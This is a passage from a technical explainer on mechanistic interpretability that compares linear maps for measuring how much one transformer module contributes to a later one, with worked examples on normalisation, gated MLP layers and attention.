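# Measuring how much one transformer module contributes to a later one by linear approximation

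## Modules, the residual stream and the quantity being measured

A transformer is the neural-network architecture behind current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a long series of modules, each of which computes on vectors that earlier modules helped to produce. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, often want to know how much one module contributes to a later module's output. One way to measure this is to replace the later module with a linear map, apply the map to the earlier module's output, and compare the result with the later module's actual output.

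### What modules read and write

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. From then on, the model keeps one vector for each token position. The length of these vectors, called the width, stays the same throughout the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main test model of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, the width is 4,096.

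Modules change the vector at each position only by addition. Each module takes the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and modules affect one another only through what they add to it. In standard terminology, a module "reads" its input from the stream and "writes" its output to it.

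Modules are either MLP layers or attention layers. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and writes the result at the current position. Because the heads' outputs are added together, an analyst can treat the whole attention layer as one module or each head as a separate module. Heads in the same layer all read the same stream, so none is a predecessor of another.

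Modern models also normalise the vector before each module. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe the two common forms in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, used in Llama 2 and similar models, skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square. We treat normalisation as the first operation inside the module, so that the stream remains an exact sum.

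Number the modules in the order in which they run. Let x_0 be the embedding, m_j the output of module j, and x_k the residual stream as module k finds it. Then

x_k = x_0 + (the sum of m_j over all earlier modules j), and m_k = f_k(x_k),

where f_k is everything that module k does to its input, normalisation included. Module j is the predecessor and module k the successor. If the successor is an attention module, x_k stands for the streams at all the positions from which it reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the same decomposition layer by layer: the stream after any layer equals the embedding plus every attention and MLP output up to that point.

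The analyst chooses how finely to divide the sum. Patrawala and colleagues merge the attention and MLP outputs of each layer into a single contribution. A coarser division treats a whole intermediate state of the stream as one node, called a checkpoint, which merges everything written before it. The sum is exact at each of these levels, but the model is still not linear, because each m_j is a nonlinear function of what came earlier.

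### Why the question has no single answer

The input x_k is a sum of parts with known origins, so it seems possible to trace each part through the successor and find how much of m_k is due to m_j. This would work perfectly if f_k were multiplication by a fixed matrix W, because the output would be W x_0 plus the sum of W m_j over all predecessors, with a separate term for each predecessor.

Elhage and colleagues apply this idea to the weights alone. They multiply the output matrix of an earlier layer by the input matrix of a later one and call the product "virtual weights", because it acts as a direct connection between layers that may be far apart. For pairs of attention heads, they reduce this product to one number by dividing its norm by the norms of the separate matrices. This number is the same for every text and describes how well the later head can read what the earlier head writes.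 How much passes between them on a particular sentence depends on the activations, so measuring it requires the vectors m_j and m_k.

Real modules contain nonlinear steps. Normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream, attention weights depend on the input, and MLP layers apply an activation function. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot linearise through MLP layers as they do through attention layers, because of the GeLU activation function.

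A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Suppose the successor squares its input and two predecessors write 1 and 2. The successor reads their sum, 3, and writes 9, but it is unclear how much of the 9 is due to the predecessor that wrote 1.

- Remove it, and the output falls from 9 to 4, which suggests 5.
- Keep it and remove the other, and the output is 1, which suggests 1.
- Multiply its output by the slope of the square at 3, which is 6, and the answer is 6.
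- Write the square as 3 times the input, with the first factor held at its actual value, and the answer is 3.

The same four rules credit the other predecessor with 8, 4, 12 and 6. The two credits add up to 9 only under the last rule, and the other rules give totals of 13, 5 and 18. All four rules are valid, and they would agree on a linear successor. They disagree on the square because its output contains a cross term, twice the product of the two inputs, which comes from both predecessors jointly. The square is a realistic example because the gated MLP layers in models such as Llama 3 multiply two functions of the same input.

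So "the contribution of j to k" has no meaning until somebody fixes a rule.

### The measurement in four steps

The rule at issue here fixes a linear map first and lets that map divide the output.

1. Run the model on an input and record the stream x_k, the outputs m_j of the predecessors, and the output m_k of the successor.
2. Replace the successor with a linear map suited to that one input.
3. Apply the map to m_j. The result is the predicted contribution, p_jk.
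4. Compare p_jk with m_k.

There are two main candidates for the second step. One is the Jacobian J_k, the matrix of derivatives of the successor's output with respect to its input, evaluated at the actual x_k. The entry in row r and column s is the rate at which coordinate r of the output changes when coordinate s of the input moves slightly. For a single token position and a stream of width 4,096, the matrix is square and has nearly 17 million entries. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes Jacobians exactly for each of the 32 layers of a Llama and an OLMo model, on 1,000 samples per layer. Its Jacobians cover a whole layer together with the stream that passes around it, so each equals the identity matrix plus the derivative of what the layer adds. Our J_k leaves out the identity, because including it would make every predecessor seem to contribute to the successor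 merely because its output is still present in the stream.

The other candidate is a frozen linearisation, a map that holds normalisation scales, attention weights and gates at the values they took on the given input. In the squaring example, the slope of 6 is the Jacobian and the fixed factor of 3 is a frozen linearisation, so the two can differ even at the same input.

The third step is a single matrix multiplication, p_jk = J_k m_j, with the frozen map replacing J_k if that is used instead. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a method that closely resembles the second and third steps. It takes the vector that a feature in one layer writes, passes it through a Jacobian computed with normalisation, attention and MLP nonlinearities frozen, and compares the result with the vector that a feature in a later layer responds to. That Jacobian runs from the output of one MLP layer to the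 input of another and so covers everything between them, whereas the measurement described here linearises only one successor.

The fourth step needs a way to compare two vectors, and for that the method uses an inner product. The familiar one is the dot product: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up. It is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. More generally, a symmetric positive semi-definite matrix M defines the inner product of a and b as a^T M b. "Positive semi-definite" means that no vector has a negative inner product with itself. With the identity matrix as M, this is the dot product again, and any other M gives some directions more weight than others. The share of predecessor j in successor k is then

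share = (p_jk^T M m_k) / (m_k^T M m_k),

the inner product of the predicted contribution with the actual output, divided by that output's inner product with itself.

*RACE* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for individual neurons within a module. It projects what a neuron writes onto the module's total update, and the sign of the projection separates neurons that support the update from those that oppose it. A very active neuron can still score close to zero if most of what it writes lies in directions that other neurons cancel. A predecessor with a long output vector can score close to zero for the same reason.

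### Direct and total effect

A share describes how a linear map divides up an output that the model has already produced. Finding out whether the successor would have behaved differently without m_j requires an intervention. The basic one is ablation, in which one removes a module's output, or replaces it with a reference value, and observes what changes. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual replacements, which include a vector of zeros, the module's average output over other inputs, and its output on one other input (resampling). They warn that using zeros can produce activations that don't occur naturally, which puts the result in doubt.

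Ablation can measure two different things. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define them in the language of causal models. The total effect of changing one variable on another is the difference that appears when the change spreads freely through everything downstream. The direct effect is the difference that appears when every other variable is set back to the value it had before the intervention. Their definitions concern effects on the model's output scores, but they carry over to a pair of modules without difficulty. The direct effect of removing m_j on module k is

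f_k(x_k − m_j) − f_k(x_k),

with the outputs of all other modules as recorded. For the total effect, the modules between j and k run again on the altered stream, and k reads whatever they now write. If no module lies between the two, the effects coincide.

The predicted contribution p_jk estimates the direct effect with the sign reversed, since the linear map predicts that removing m_j will change the output by −p_jk. The difference between the predicted and actual changes is the linearisation error. In the squaring example, removing the 1 changes the output by −5, while the Jacobian predicts −6, and removing the 2 changes it by −8, while the Jacobian predicts −12. The error here is the square of the number removed. Derivatives are accurate for small changes, but removing a module's whole output is often not a small change.

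Edge patching measures the direct effect without any approximation. Because module k's input is a sum, the technique can change m_j in that sum and leave it unchanged everywhere else. An automated search that tests connections this way needs one run of the model for each element it patches, which Ferrando and colleagues call impractical for large models. A linear approximation can instead score every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass.

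A variable can have a strong direct effect on another but no total effect. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model in which a variable y equals x plus a function of x and the input u, where x normally equals u. If the function is −x, y is always zero, so ablating x changes nothing even though x feeds directly into y at full strength. They call this erasure. In self-repair, the function is zero when x has its normal value and u otherwise. Setting x to zero then leaves y at u, because the function replaces what x contributed.

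Both patterns occur in a real model. One study measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using both direct effect and resampling ablation on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. The direct effect was larger on most prompts and layers, contrary to the expectation that ablation would show larger effects because it can also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. In the middle layers, changes in later modules made up for about 70% of the effect lost through ablation. A predicted contribution that matches the direct effect perfectly may therefore still be a poor guide to what would happen if the predecessor were deleted from the running model.

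### Projection onto token scores

An older and simpler way to read a module's output is to measure what it adds directly to the model's logits. A matrix called the unembedding turns the last state of the stream into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. That state is a sum, so each module's output contributes its own term to each logit. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution and give its formula as the dot product of m_j with the token's column of the unembedding. The final normalisation would break the additivity, so McGrath and colleagues hold its scale at the value from the actual run. The map from module output to logit is then exactly linear, and the result is essentially the module's direct effect on the logit.

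This resembles the four-step measurement, but uses the final readout instead of a successor module. *IG-Lens* (2026) states explicitly that its readout contains only the final normalisation and the unembedding, with no attention or MLP. Its method splits a token's probability exactly among the layers by tracking how that probability changes from one state of the residual stream to the next. The split shows how the readout changes with depth, but not which earlier modules caused a given layer to write what it wrote.

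McGrath and colleagues argue that interpreting a module's contribution by projecting its output into the vocabulary assumes that only its direct effect on the logits matters. The evidence favours their objection over the view in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) that one can interpret any module's contribution directly this way. In their experiments, the early layers had almost no direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, so nearly everything those layers did for the answer went through later modules. Later layers may also partly cancel a module's output before the readout. Patrawala and colleagues find that neighbouring layers tend to write partly opposed vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in the model families that show the pattern.

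In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, an "induction head" in the second layer attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. To find the right position, it relies on a first-layer head that writes information about the previous token. Projecting the induction head's output onto token scores shows its effect on the prediction, but not its dependence on the first-layer head. A linear map with frozen attention weights would not capture that dependence either, because the first-layer head acts by changing those weights.

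### An example with two predecessors

To illustrate the arithmetic of shares, take a residual stream of width 2 with no embedding, so that x_0 = (0, 0). Predecessor A writes (3, 0) to it and predecessor B writes (0, 1). The successor reads their sum, (3, 1), and multiplies it by diag(0.2, 1), giving the output (0.6, 1).

The successor is linear, so its Jacobian is that diagonal matrix at every input and linearising it introduces no error. Any disagreement about how to divide (0.6, 1) between A and B must therefore come from the comparison in the fourth step.

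## Replacing normalisation and MLP layers with a linear map

The successor in that example was already linear. A real successor first normalises its input, and an MLP layer then applies an activation function. These operations are nonlinear, so an analyst must choose a linear map to replace the successor before passing A and B through it separately. Researchers have used four such maps: the Jacobian at the actual input, a frozen linearisation, an average of Jacobians along a path, and a matrix fitted to data. They differ in how much computation they need and, more fundamentally, in what the predicted contributions add up to.

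### The Jacobian and its cost

Computing J_k requires the successor's weights and a single recorded input, x_k. The product J_k m_j is the rate at which the successor's output would change if module j's output, m_j, were scaled up slightly.

Writing out the whole matrix takes a lot of computation, because automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing derivatives, produces it one row or one column at a time. But the measurement needs only the matrix's product with particular vectors. A Jacobian-vector product computes J_k m_j directly by carrying the direction m_j through the successor's operations alongside the ordinary values. This takes about as much computation as one or two extra runs of that module, and it is done once for each predecessor.

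Shares take even less compute. The numerator of the share, p_jk^T M m_k, equals m_j^T (J_k^T M m_k), and the vector in brackets is the same for every predecessor. One backward pass through the successor computes this vector, and each predecessor then needs only one dot product. The same shortcuts work for a frozen linearisation, because the software can compute it as the Jacobian of a slightly altered module.

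### Why the Jacobian's contributions cancel

RMSNorm computes

norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, where r is the square root of (the mean of the squared entries of x, plus ε).

Here γ is the learned weight, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, multiplying x by any positive number c also multiplies r by c, so norm(x) stays the same. The rest of the module depends on x only through norm(x), so f_k(c x_k) = f_k(x_k). LayerNorm has the same property, since the mean and the standard deviation both scale with x.

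Euler's theorem turns this into a statement about derivatives. A function is homogeneous of degree d if f(cx) = c^d f(x) for every positive c, and the theorem is that such a function satisfies J x = d f(x). The proof takes one line: differentiate both sides with respect to c, which gives J(cx) x on the left and d c^(d−1) f(x) on the right, and set c = 1. A module behind a normalisation step has degree 0, so J_k x_k = 0. Since x_k is the embedding plus all the predecessors' outputs,

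J_k x_0 + (the sum of J_k m_j over all predecessors) = 0.

The predicted contributions sum to exactly zero, regardless of the successor's activation function, its biases or the magnitude of its output. The shares therefore also sum to zero under any inner product.

The example shows this when an RMSNorm with γ = 1 is placed in front of the successor. Its Jacobian is (1/r)(I − x x^T / ‖x‖²), where I is the identity matrix and ‖x‖² is the squared length of x. This matrix removes the part of a vector that lies along x and divides the rest by r. The stream is (3, 1), so ‖x‖² = 10 and r = √5. The vectors below omit the common factor 1/√5. The part of A's output (3, 0) along the stream is (2.7, 0.9), which leaves (0.3, −0.9). The part of B's output (0, 1) along the stream is (0.3, 0.1), which leaves (−0.3, 0.9). Multiplying these remainders by diag(0.2, 1) gives (0.06, −0.9) and (−0.06, 0.9), which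 still cancel, while the successor actually writes (0.6, 1) in the same units.

A supplied nine tenths of the stream's squared length, but A and B have contributions of equal size. This happens whenever two predecessors make up the whole stream. A's contribution even points away from the actual output, because a little more of A would raise r and so shrink the second coordinate, which B alone supplied. These contributions correctly describe the effects of small changes, but we can't use them to divide the output between A and B, because they sum to zero rather than to the output.

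The constant ε makes the result very slightly inexact. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated by how much for LayerNorm. They used "gradient × input", which multiplies each input entry by the derivative of the network's output with respect to it, and compared the total of these scores before and after the normalisation step. The total before the step is the total after it multiplied by ε / (ε + the variance of x). With ε at 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 remains. They plotted the effect on a model and called it "relevance collapse". In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved for image transformers that the Jacobian of LayerNorm times its input likewise goes to zero as ε does.

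### Holding the scale fixed

The standard fix is to treat r as a constant. Ali and colleagues arrived at this from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that passes a score backwards through a network under rules meant to keep its total the same from layer to layer. They could implement it without programming a new rule, by marking the denominator as "detached", which makes automatic differentiation treat it as a fixed number, and then running ordinary gradient × input. Detaching the denominator doesn't change the model's output, because the fixed number is the one the model computes anyway.

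With r fixed, RMSNorm is multiplication by the diagonal matrix diag(γ) / r, so it can be applied separately to each part of any decomposition of the stream and the results summed. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this matrix to carry separate components of the stream through a model side by side. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that LayerNorm's remaining operations, including subtracting the mean, are linear once the standard deviation is constant.

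In the example, again without the factor 1/√5, freezing the scale leaves A at (3, 0) and B at (0, 1). Multiplying by diag(0.2, 1) gives (0.6, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to the successor's output. The frozen map therefore shows which part of the module's output came from which part of its input, given the scale that the module actually used. It takes the same amount of computation as the Jacobian, or slightly less, because there are fewer derivatives to compute.

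Freezing the scale leaves out each predecessor's effect on it. The frozen approximation gives A no effect on the second coordinate, but in the real module A makes r more than three times as large as B alone would, which cuts the second coordinate to less than a third of what it would be without A. A predecessor that wrote a huge vector in a direction the successor's weights map to zero would get a share of zero, even though it would weaken the successor's response to everything else.

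### ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU

Once the scale is constant, the total depends on the activation function and can again be predicted with Euler's theorem. We write z for the input to one neuron and ignore biases for now.

ReLU returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Because ReLU is homogeneous of degree 1, its slope times z equals its output exactly. The Jacobian and the frozen linearisation are therefore the same map, and an MLP layer with ReLU needs no special treatment beyond its normalisation step. Mehri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks built from piecewise-linear functions. They think it explains why gradient-based explanations worked well on older image networks but less well on transformers.

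GELU, which GPT-2 and Gemma use, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its slope is Φ(z) + z φ(z), where φ is the bell curve. At z = 1 the output is 0.84, but slope times z is 1.08, which is 29% too high. At z = −1 the output is −0.16 and slope times z is +0.08, so even the sign is wrong. Holding Φ(z) at its computed value turns GELU into multiplication by a fixed number, which reproduces the output exactly. The same method works for SiLU (also called Swish), which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, if the sigmoid is held fixed. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists this as the "identity rule" among its propagation rules for transformers. However, at z = −1 the frozen slope of GELU is +0.16 while the true slope is −0.08, so the frozen map predicts that a small change in z will move the output in the wrong direction.

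SwiGLU, the gated design in Llama 3, is harder. Write n for the normalised input. The layer multiplies n by two different matrices, applies SiLU to one result, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and projects back to the width of the stream:

m_k = W_out (SiLU(W_gate n) ⊙ W_up n).

A purely bilinear layer is the same layer without SiLU. Doubling its input n quadruples its output, so the layer has degree 2 and its Jacobian times its input is twice its output. Mehri and colleagues prove this for the product of any two functions whose own contributions add up to their outputs.

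A and B illustrate the doubling. Suppose a successor with no normalisation writes the product of the stream's two coordinates, 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second, so the Jacobian credits A with 3 × 1 = 3 and B with 1 × 3 = 3, a total of 6 for an output of 3. Each credit is correct as the effect of a single removal, because removing either A or B alone takes the output from 3 to 0. But since each credit equals the whole output, they can't both be portions of it.

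One correction freezes one of the two factors. With the first coordinate held at 3, B gets 3 and A gets nothing. With the second held at 1, A gets 3 and B gets nothing. Another correction leaves both factors free and halves the result, which gives 1.5 each. Mehri and colleagues show that any pair of weights on the two branches restores the correct total as long as the weights sum to 1, so there is no algebraic reason to prefer equal halves. They recommend halving when the contributions through both branches add up properly, since it keeps information from both, and freezing when the contributions through one branch do not add up properly. Jafari and colleagues also halve, to avoid what they call "spurious doubling".

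SwiGLU differs from the bilinear case because of the SiLU. For a neuron whose gate input is a, the full Jacobian's contributions sum to the output times 2 + a(1 − sigmoid(a)). This factor is 2.27 at a = 1, 1.27 at a = −1, and 0.24 at a = −2. Halving therefore gives the right total only if the sigmoid is also held fixed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) freezes the RMSNorm denominator and the sigmoid inside SiLU, and halves the gradients through the product.

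An alternative is to freeze the whole gate branch, including SiLU, and let only W_up n vary. The contributions add up to the same total but are divided differently among the predecessors. A predecessor that affects the successor only through the gate gets zero under this rule, whereas halving gives it half of what passes through the product. Halving seems the better default for tracing influence between modules because it doesn't exclude influence through the gate. But the equal split is a convention, so a study that reports shares for a gated model should state which rule it used.

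Hong and colleagues avoid the choice by giving up linearity. They hold each neuron's activation fixed and divide it among the components of the stream by applying a softmax to the amounts that each component adds to the neuron's input. A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Suppose a GELU neuron receives 2 from one component and −1 from another, and so outputs 0.84. The frozen rule credits them with 1.68 and −0.84, while the softmax gives 0.80 and 0.04. Both splits add up to 0.84, but the softmax gives positive credit to a component that lowered the neuron's input, and it would give some credit even to a component that added nothing.

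The split is still useful in practice. Hong and colleagues gave models questions along with false information, used their decomposition to find the 30% of tokens most responsible for an "untruthful" direction in the stream, and masked them. For Llama-2-7b-chat, this raised accuracy on a set of factual prompts from 10% to 43%, compared with 26% for an existing method that masked the same number of tokens. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the existing method did better with both smaller Qwen2 models. That method was a probe, not the frozen linear rule, so the comparison can't show which way of dividing a neuron is better.

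### Where the bias terms go

Many models add constant vectors inside their modules, and no predecessor wrote those. For a ReLU layer behind LayerNorm there are three: the offset β at the end of the normalisation, the bias b_in before the activation function and the bias b_out after the final projection. Let g be the list of ones and zeros that marks the active neurons. Then the successor's output is exactly

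m_k = F_k x_k + c_k, with c_k = W_out (g ⊙ (W_in β + b_in)) + b_out,

where F_k is the frozen linear map. The embedding's contribution and those of all the predecessors add up to m_k − c_k, the output minus the bias terms. Although the biases themselves are fixed weights, c_k varies from input to input, because β and b_in pass through whichever neurons are active.

It is cleanest to report c_k as a separate contributor. Mehri and colleagues do the equivalent with FullGrad, which multiplies each bias by the derivative with respect to it and counts the product as a contribution. Dividing c_k among the predecessors would make their shares sum to 1 but would credit them with something they didn't supply. In models with RMSNorm and no biases, c_k is zero, so no choice is needed.

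A linear approximation that uses the full Jacobian also has a constant term. Jafari and colleagues write the general linear approximation of a layer as the Jacobian times the input plus a remainder, which contains the constants and the approximation error. When the layer begins by normalising its input, the Jacobian times the input is zero, so the remainder is the entire output.

### Freezing a whole model

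If these substitutions are exact for one module, they should be exact for a complete model. Golden (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* by freezing the scale of every normalisation step, the nonlinear factor of every activation function and every attention weight. In SwiGLU he froze the whole gate branch. He called the derivative of the altered model the "detached Jacobian". It has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the results should give the model's final vector.

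On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobian reproduced the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−3 in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, repeats the test in 64-bit arithmetic and reports errors below 10^−13 for the same three families, up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. Golden also found that the detached Jacobian reproduces the outputs of individual layers and of their attention and MLP modules, which is the level that matters for measuring how much one module contributes to a later one.

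The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, so it comes from rounding, not from the substitution. This result is a good check on the code but less of a discovery about language models, because the algebra guarantees it for any module that can be written as an input-dependent matrix times its input. Mehri and colleagues use their own version of the test, the gap between the output and the summed contributions, to verify their theory and implementation.

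Exact reconstruction also doesn't determine a unique map. For any successor, the matrix m_k x_k^T / ‖x_k‖² also returns m_k when applied to x_k. It would credit A with nine tenths of the output and B with one tenth, in both coordinates, whatever the successor does. The frozen map is preferable because it is built from the module's actual weights, but reconstruction error can't measure that advantage. Even a map built from the weights may be wrong about how the module responds to a changed input. Golden stresses that his matrices hold only at the input where he computed them and would be very different a short distance away. His change of wording between versions, from "locally linear" to "pointwise" linear, is consistent with this.

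The compute requirements he reports are for whole models. Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token input took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B on a 24 GB graphics card, and 20 seconds with Qwen 3 14B in 64-bit arithmetic on a 40 GB card. For longer inputs he used Lanczos iteration, which finds a matrix's most important directions from matrix-vector products, without building the matrix. This gave him the top 16 directions per token for inputs of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. A single successor at a single token position takes far less computation.

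Hong and colleagues chain frozen maps to carry each component through successive layers, then multiply the result by a token's column of the unembedding. This splits the token's logit into one part per component. The method extends the direct projection onto token scores described earlier by including what a component contributed through later modules, though only with those modules' scales, attention weights and neuron activations held fixed.

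### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients takes a different approach to the mismatch between slope and output. It chooses a baseline input, moves in a straight line from there to the actual input, and averages the Jacobian over the whole line. For a successor with baseline stream b,

average J = the integral from 0 to 1 of J_k(b + α(x_k − b)) dα.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, multiplying this average by x_k − b gives exactly f_k(x_k) − f_k(b). If b is the residual stream from another prompt, x_k − b is the sum of the differences between each module's outputs on the two prompts. The method then divides the change in the successor's output among those modules, so it explains why the output differs from the baseline output rather than explaining the whole output. Constant biases outside the nonlinearity cancel because they appear in both outputs.

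In the squaring example from the previous section, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 6 as the input goes from 0 to 3, so its average is 3, the same value the frozen rule gave. More generally, for a function of degree d, averaging the Jacobian from a baseline of zero gives the Jacobian at the input divided by d. A purely bilinear layer has degree 2, so integrated gradients from zero and the halving rule are equivalent on it.

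A zero baseline works badly when the stream passes through a normalisation step. Only the scale of the stream changes along the line from zero to x_k, so the normalised vector stays almost constant except very close to zero, where the stream's norm is so small that ε dominates the denominator. The whole total comes from that small part of the path. Over the rest of the path, the Jacobian is proportional to 1/α, so the contributions that cancel each other grow as the path nears zero. The table shows A and B after the RMSNorm under three of the maps, with ε = 0.00001 and the common factor 1/√5 left out.

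| Linear map | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian at the actual input | (0.3, −0.9) | (−0.3, 0.9) | (0, 0) |
| Frozen scale | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Jacobian averaged from a zero baseline | (4.9, −5.6) | (−1.9, 6.6) | (3, 1) |

The sum in the last row is right, but the individual entries depend on ε. Making ε ten times smaller would change A to (5.2, −6.7), although the model's output would hardly change. Mehri and colleagues approximate the integral numerically with 50 steps, but 50 evenly spaced points ending at the actual input would recover less than 1% of the total here. A baseline taken from a real prompt avoids both problems as long as the line between the two streams stays well away from zero.

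Each step on the path needs its own derivative, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as one Jacobian-vector product. There is little evidence that the extra computation helps. Jafari and colleagues compared integrated gradients with their frozen and halved rules for finding the features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and judged the results about equally faithful. Mehri and colleagues tested an image transformer by covering the parts of each picture that a method ranked most important and recording how fast accuracy fell. Averaged over four datasets, integrated gradients scored 36.6, plain gradient × input 37.0 and a random ranking 26.9, where higher is better.

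In the same experiment, the frozen rules did not reliably improve gradient × input. They raised its score only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on a set of medical X-rays they lowered it from 25.5 to 21.6. The large gain, from 48.1 to 62.8, came with a variant of FullGrad that adds up contributions at every layer. So a correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual contributions are good. These scores concern the influence of image regions on a final classification through the entire network, so they are only indirect evidence about one module's contribution to another.

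### Fitting a matrix to data

The maps so far are derived from the successor's weights and hold for one input or one pair of inputs. Another approach ignores the weights and uses many examples of a module's inputs and outputs to find the single matrix that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. This requires computation up front to run the model on the examples and solve a least-squares problem, but the same matrix can then be used for every input.

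In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted matrices of this kind for two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT. They wanted to read a model's prediction early and skip the remaining layers. They sampled 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia, recorded the residual stream at one random position in each, and fitted the matrices to predict the stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one. At most layers, predictions made with the fitted matrices matched the model's final prediction 15 to 40 percentage points more often than predictions made from the unchanged earlier stream. For GPT-2, agreement fell by 5.5% when they fitted the matrices on Wikipedia and tested them on news text, and by 8% when they did the reverse.

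In a further experiment, closer to the present problem, they replaced sub-modules of a 24-layer GPT-2. For each attention layer, they fitted a matrix that maps its normalised input to its output. They also fitted a matrix for each MLP layer and others for the normalisation steps. Then they ran the model with all the sub-modules of one type replaced from a given layer onwards. From about layer 7, each of these partial replacements preserved the model's top prediction better than replacing all the remaining layers with a single matrix, and replacing attention preserved it best.

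A fitted matrix describes what the successor tends to write, given what it tends to read, so it is poor at separating the contributions of different predecessors. For example, if module A writes (3, 0) whenever module B writes (0, 1), the data contain only their sum. Every matrix that maps (3, 1) to the right output then fits equally well, however it divides that output between A and B. Real predecessors are less strongly correlated, but they all respond to the same text, so the regression still divides the output partly according to which predecessor outputs happen to occur together. The contributions also add up to the fitted prediction rather than to m_k, which leaves an unexplained remainder on every input. Fitted maps suit questions about how nearly linear a type of module is on average, but the frozen map and the Jacobian are better justified for a particular sentence.

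The matrix fitted to replace an attention layer uses only the current position, so it removes all movement of information between tokens in the layers it replaces. It therefore can't show what an earlier module at another position contributed, which is usually what one wants to know about an attention layer. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 often finishes gathering context in its early layers, and that late attention adds something important only in more delicate cases.

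## Attention as the successor: values, queries and keys

Because an attention head writes a weighted sum of what it reads at many positions, an earlier module can affect it either by changing the material it copies or by changing the weights. There are three routes:

- **Values.** The predecessor writes something at a source position, and the head copies it to the current position.
- **Query.** The predecessor writes something at the current position that changes which positions receive weight.
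- **Keys.** The predecessor writes something at a source position that changes how much weight that position receives.

Elhage and colleagues call these V-, Q- and K-composition. The same predecessor can use all three, since a module normally writes at every position.

Let i be the current position, s any position up to and including i, and n_s the normalised stream at s. The head then computes

S_s = (W_Q n_i) · (W_K n_s) / √d,

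a_s = exp(S_s) / (the sum of exp(S_t) over all positions t up to i),

m_k = the sum of a_s v_s over all s, where v_s = W_O W_V n_s.

Here W_Q n_i is the query, W_K n_s is a key, d is their dimension, S_s is the score, a_s is the attention weight and v_s is the value as it arrives in the stream. The second line is a softmax. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, but rotation is linear, so what follows still holds.

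### The value route is exactly linear

Freeze the attention weights at the values they took on the given input, along with the normalisation scale r_s at each position. Each v_s is then linear in the stream at s, so it splits exactly among the modules that wrote there. If m_j(s) is what module j wrote at position s, its predicted contribution is

p_jk = the sum over s of a_s W_O W_V (γ ⊙ m_j(s)) / r_s.

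Adding these contributions to the embedding's contribution gives m_k exactly, apart from bias terms. The sum has one term for each pair of predecessor and source position, so it shows which module each contribution came from and which position the head read it from. The bias terms are simpler than in an MLP layer. Because the attention weights add up to 1, a bias in the values adds the same vector to the head's output on every input.

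An attention weight is a poor measure of contribution, since a position with a large weight may hold a value close to zero. Language models often put a large weight on the first token and copy almost nothing from it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, compared two ways of tracing credit back to the input tokens of GPT-2 small. When they used only attention weights and neuron activations, the first token ranked as most important on 32% of the prompts in one task. This never happened when they also counted how far each value pointed along the module's actual output.

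### How the softmax removes credit

The value route holds the attention weights fixed, although they also depend on earlier modules. To include the query and key routes, we have to follow a predecessor's output through the attention scores and then the softmax.

The scores are fairly easy to split among earlier modules. With the keys held fixed, S_s is linear in the normalised stream at the current position, so it splits exactly into one part for each module that wrote there. With the query held fixed, it splits exactly among the modules that wrote at position s. But each split accounts for the whole of S_s, so adding them together would count the score twice, as happens with the product in a gated MLP layer.

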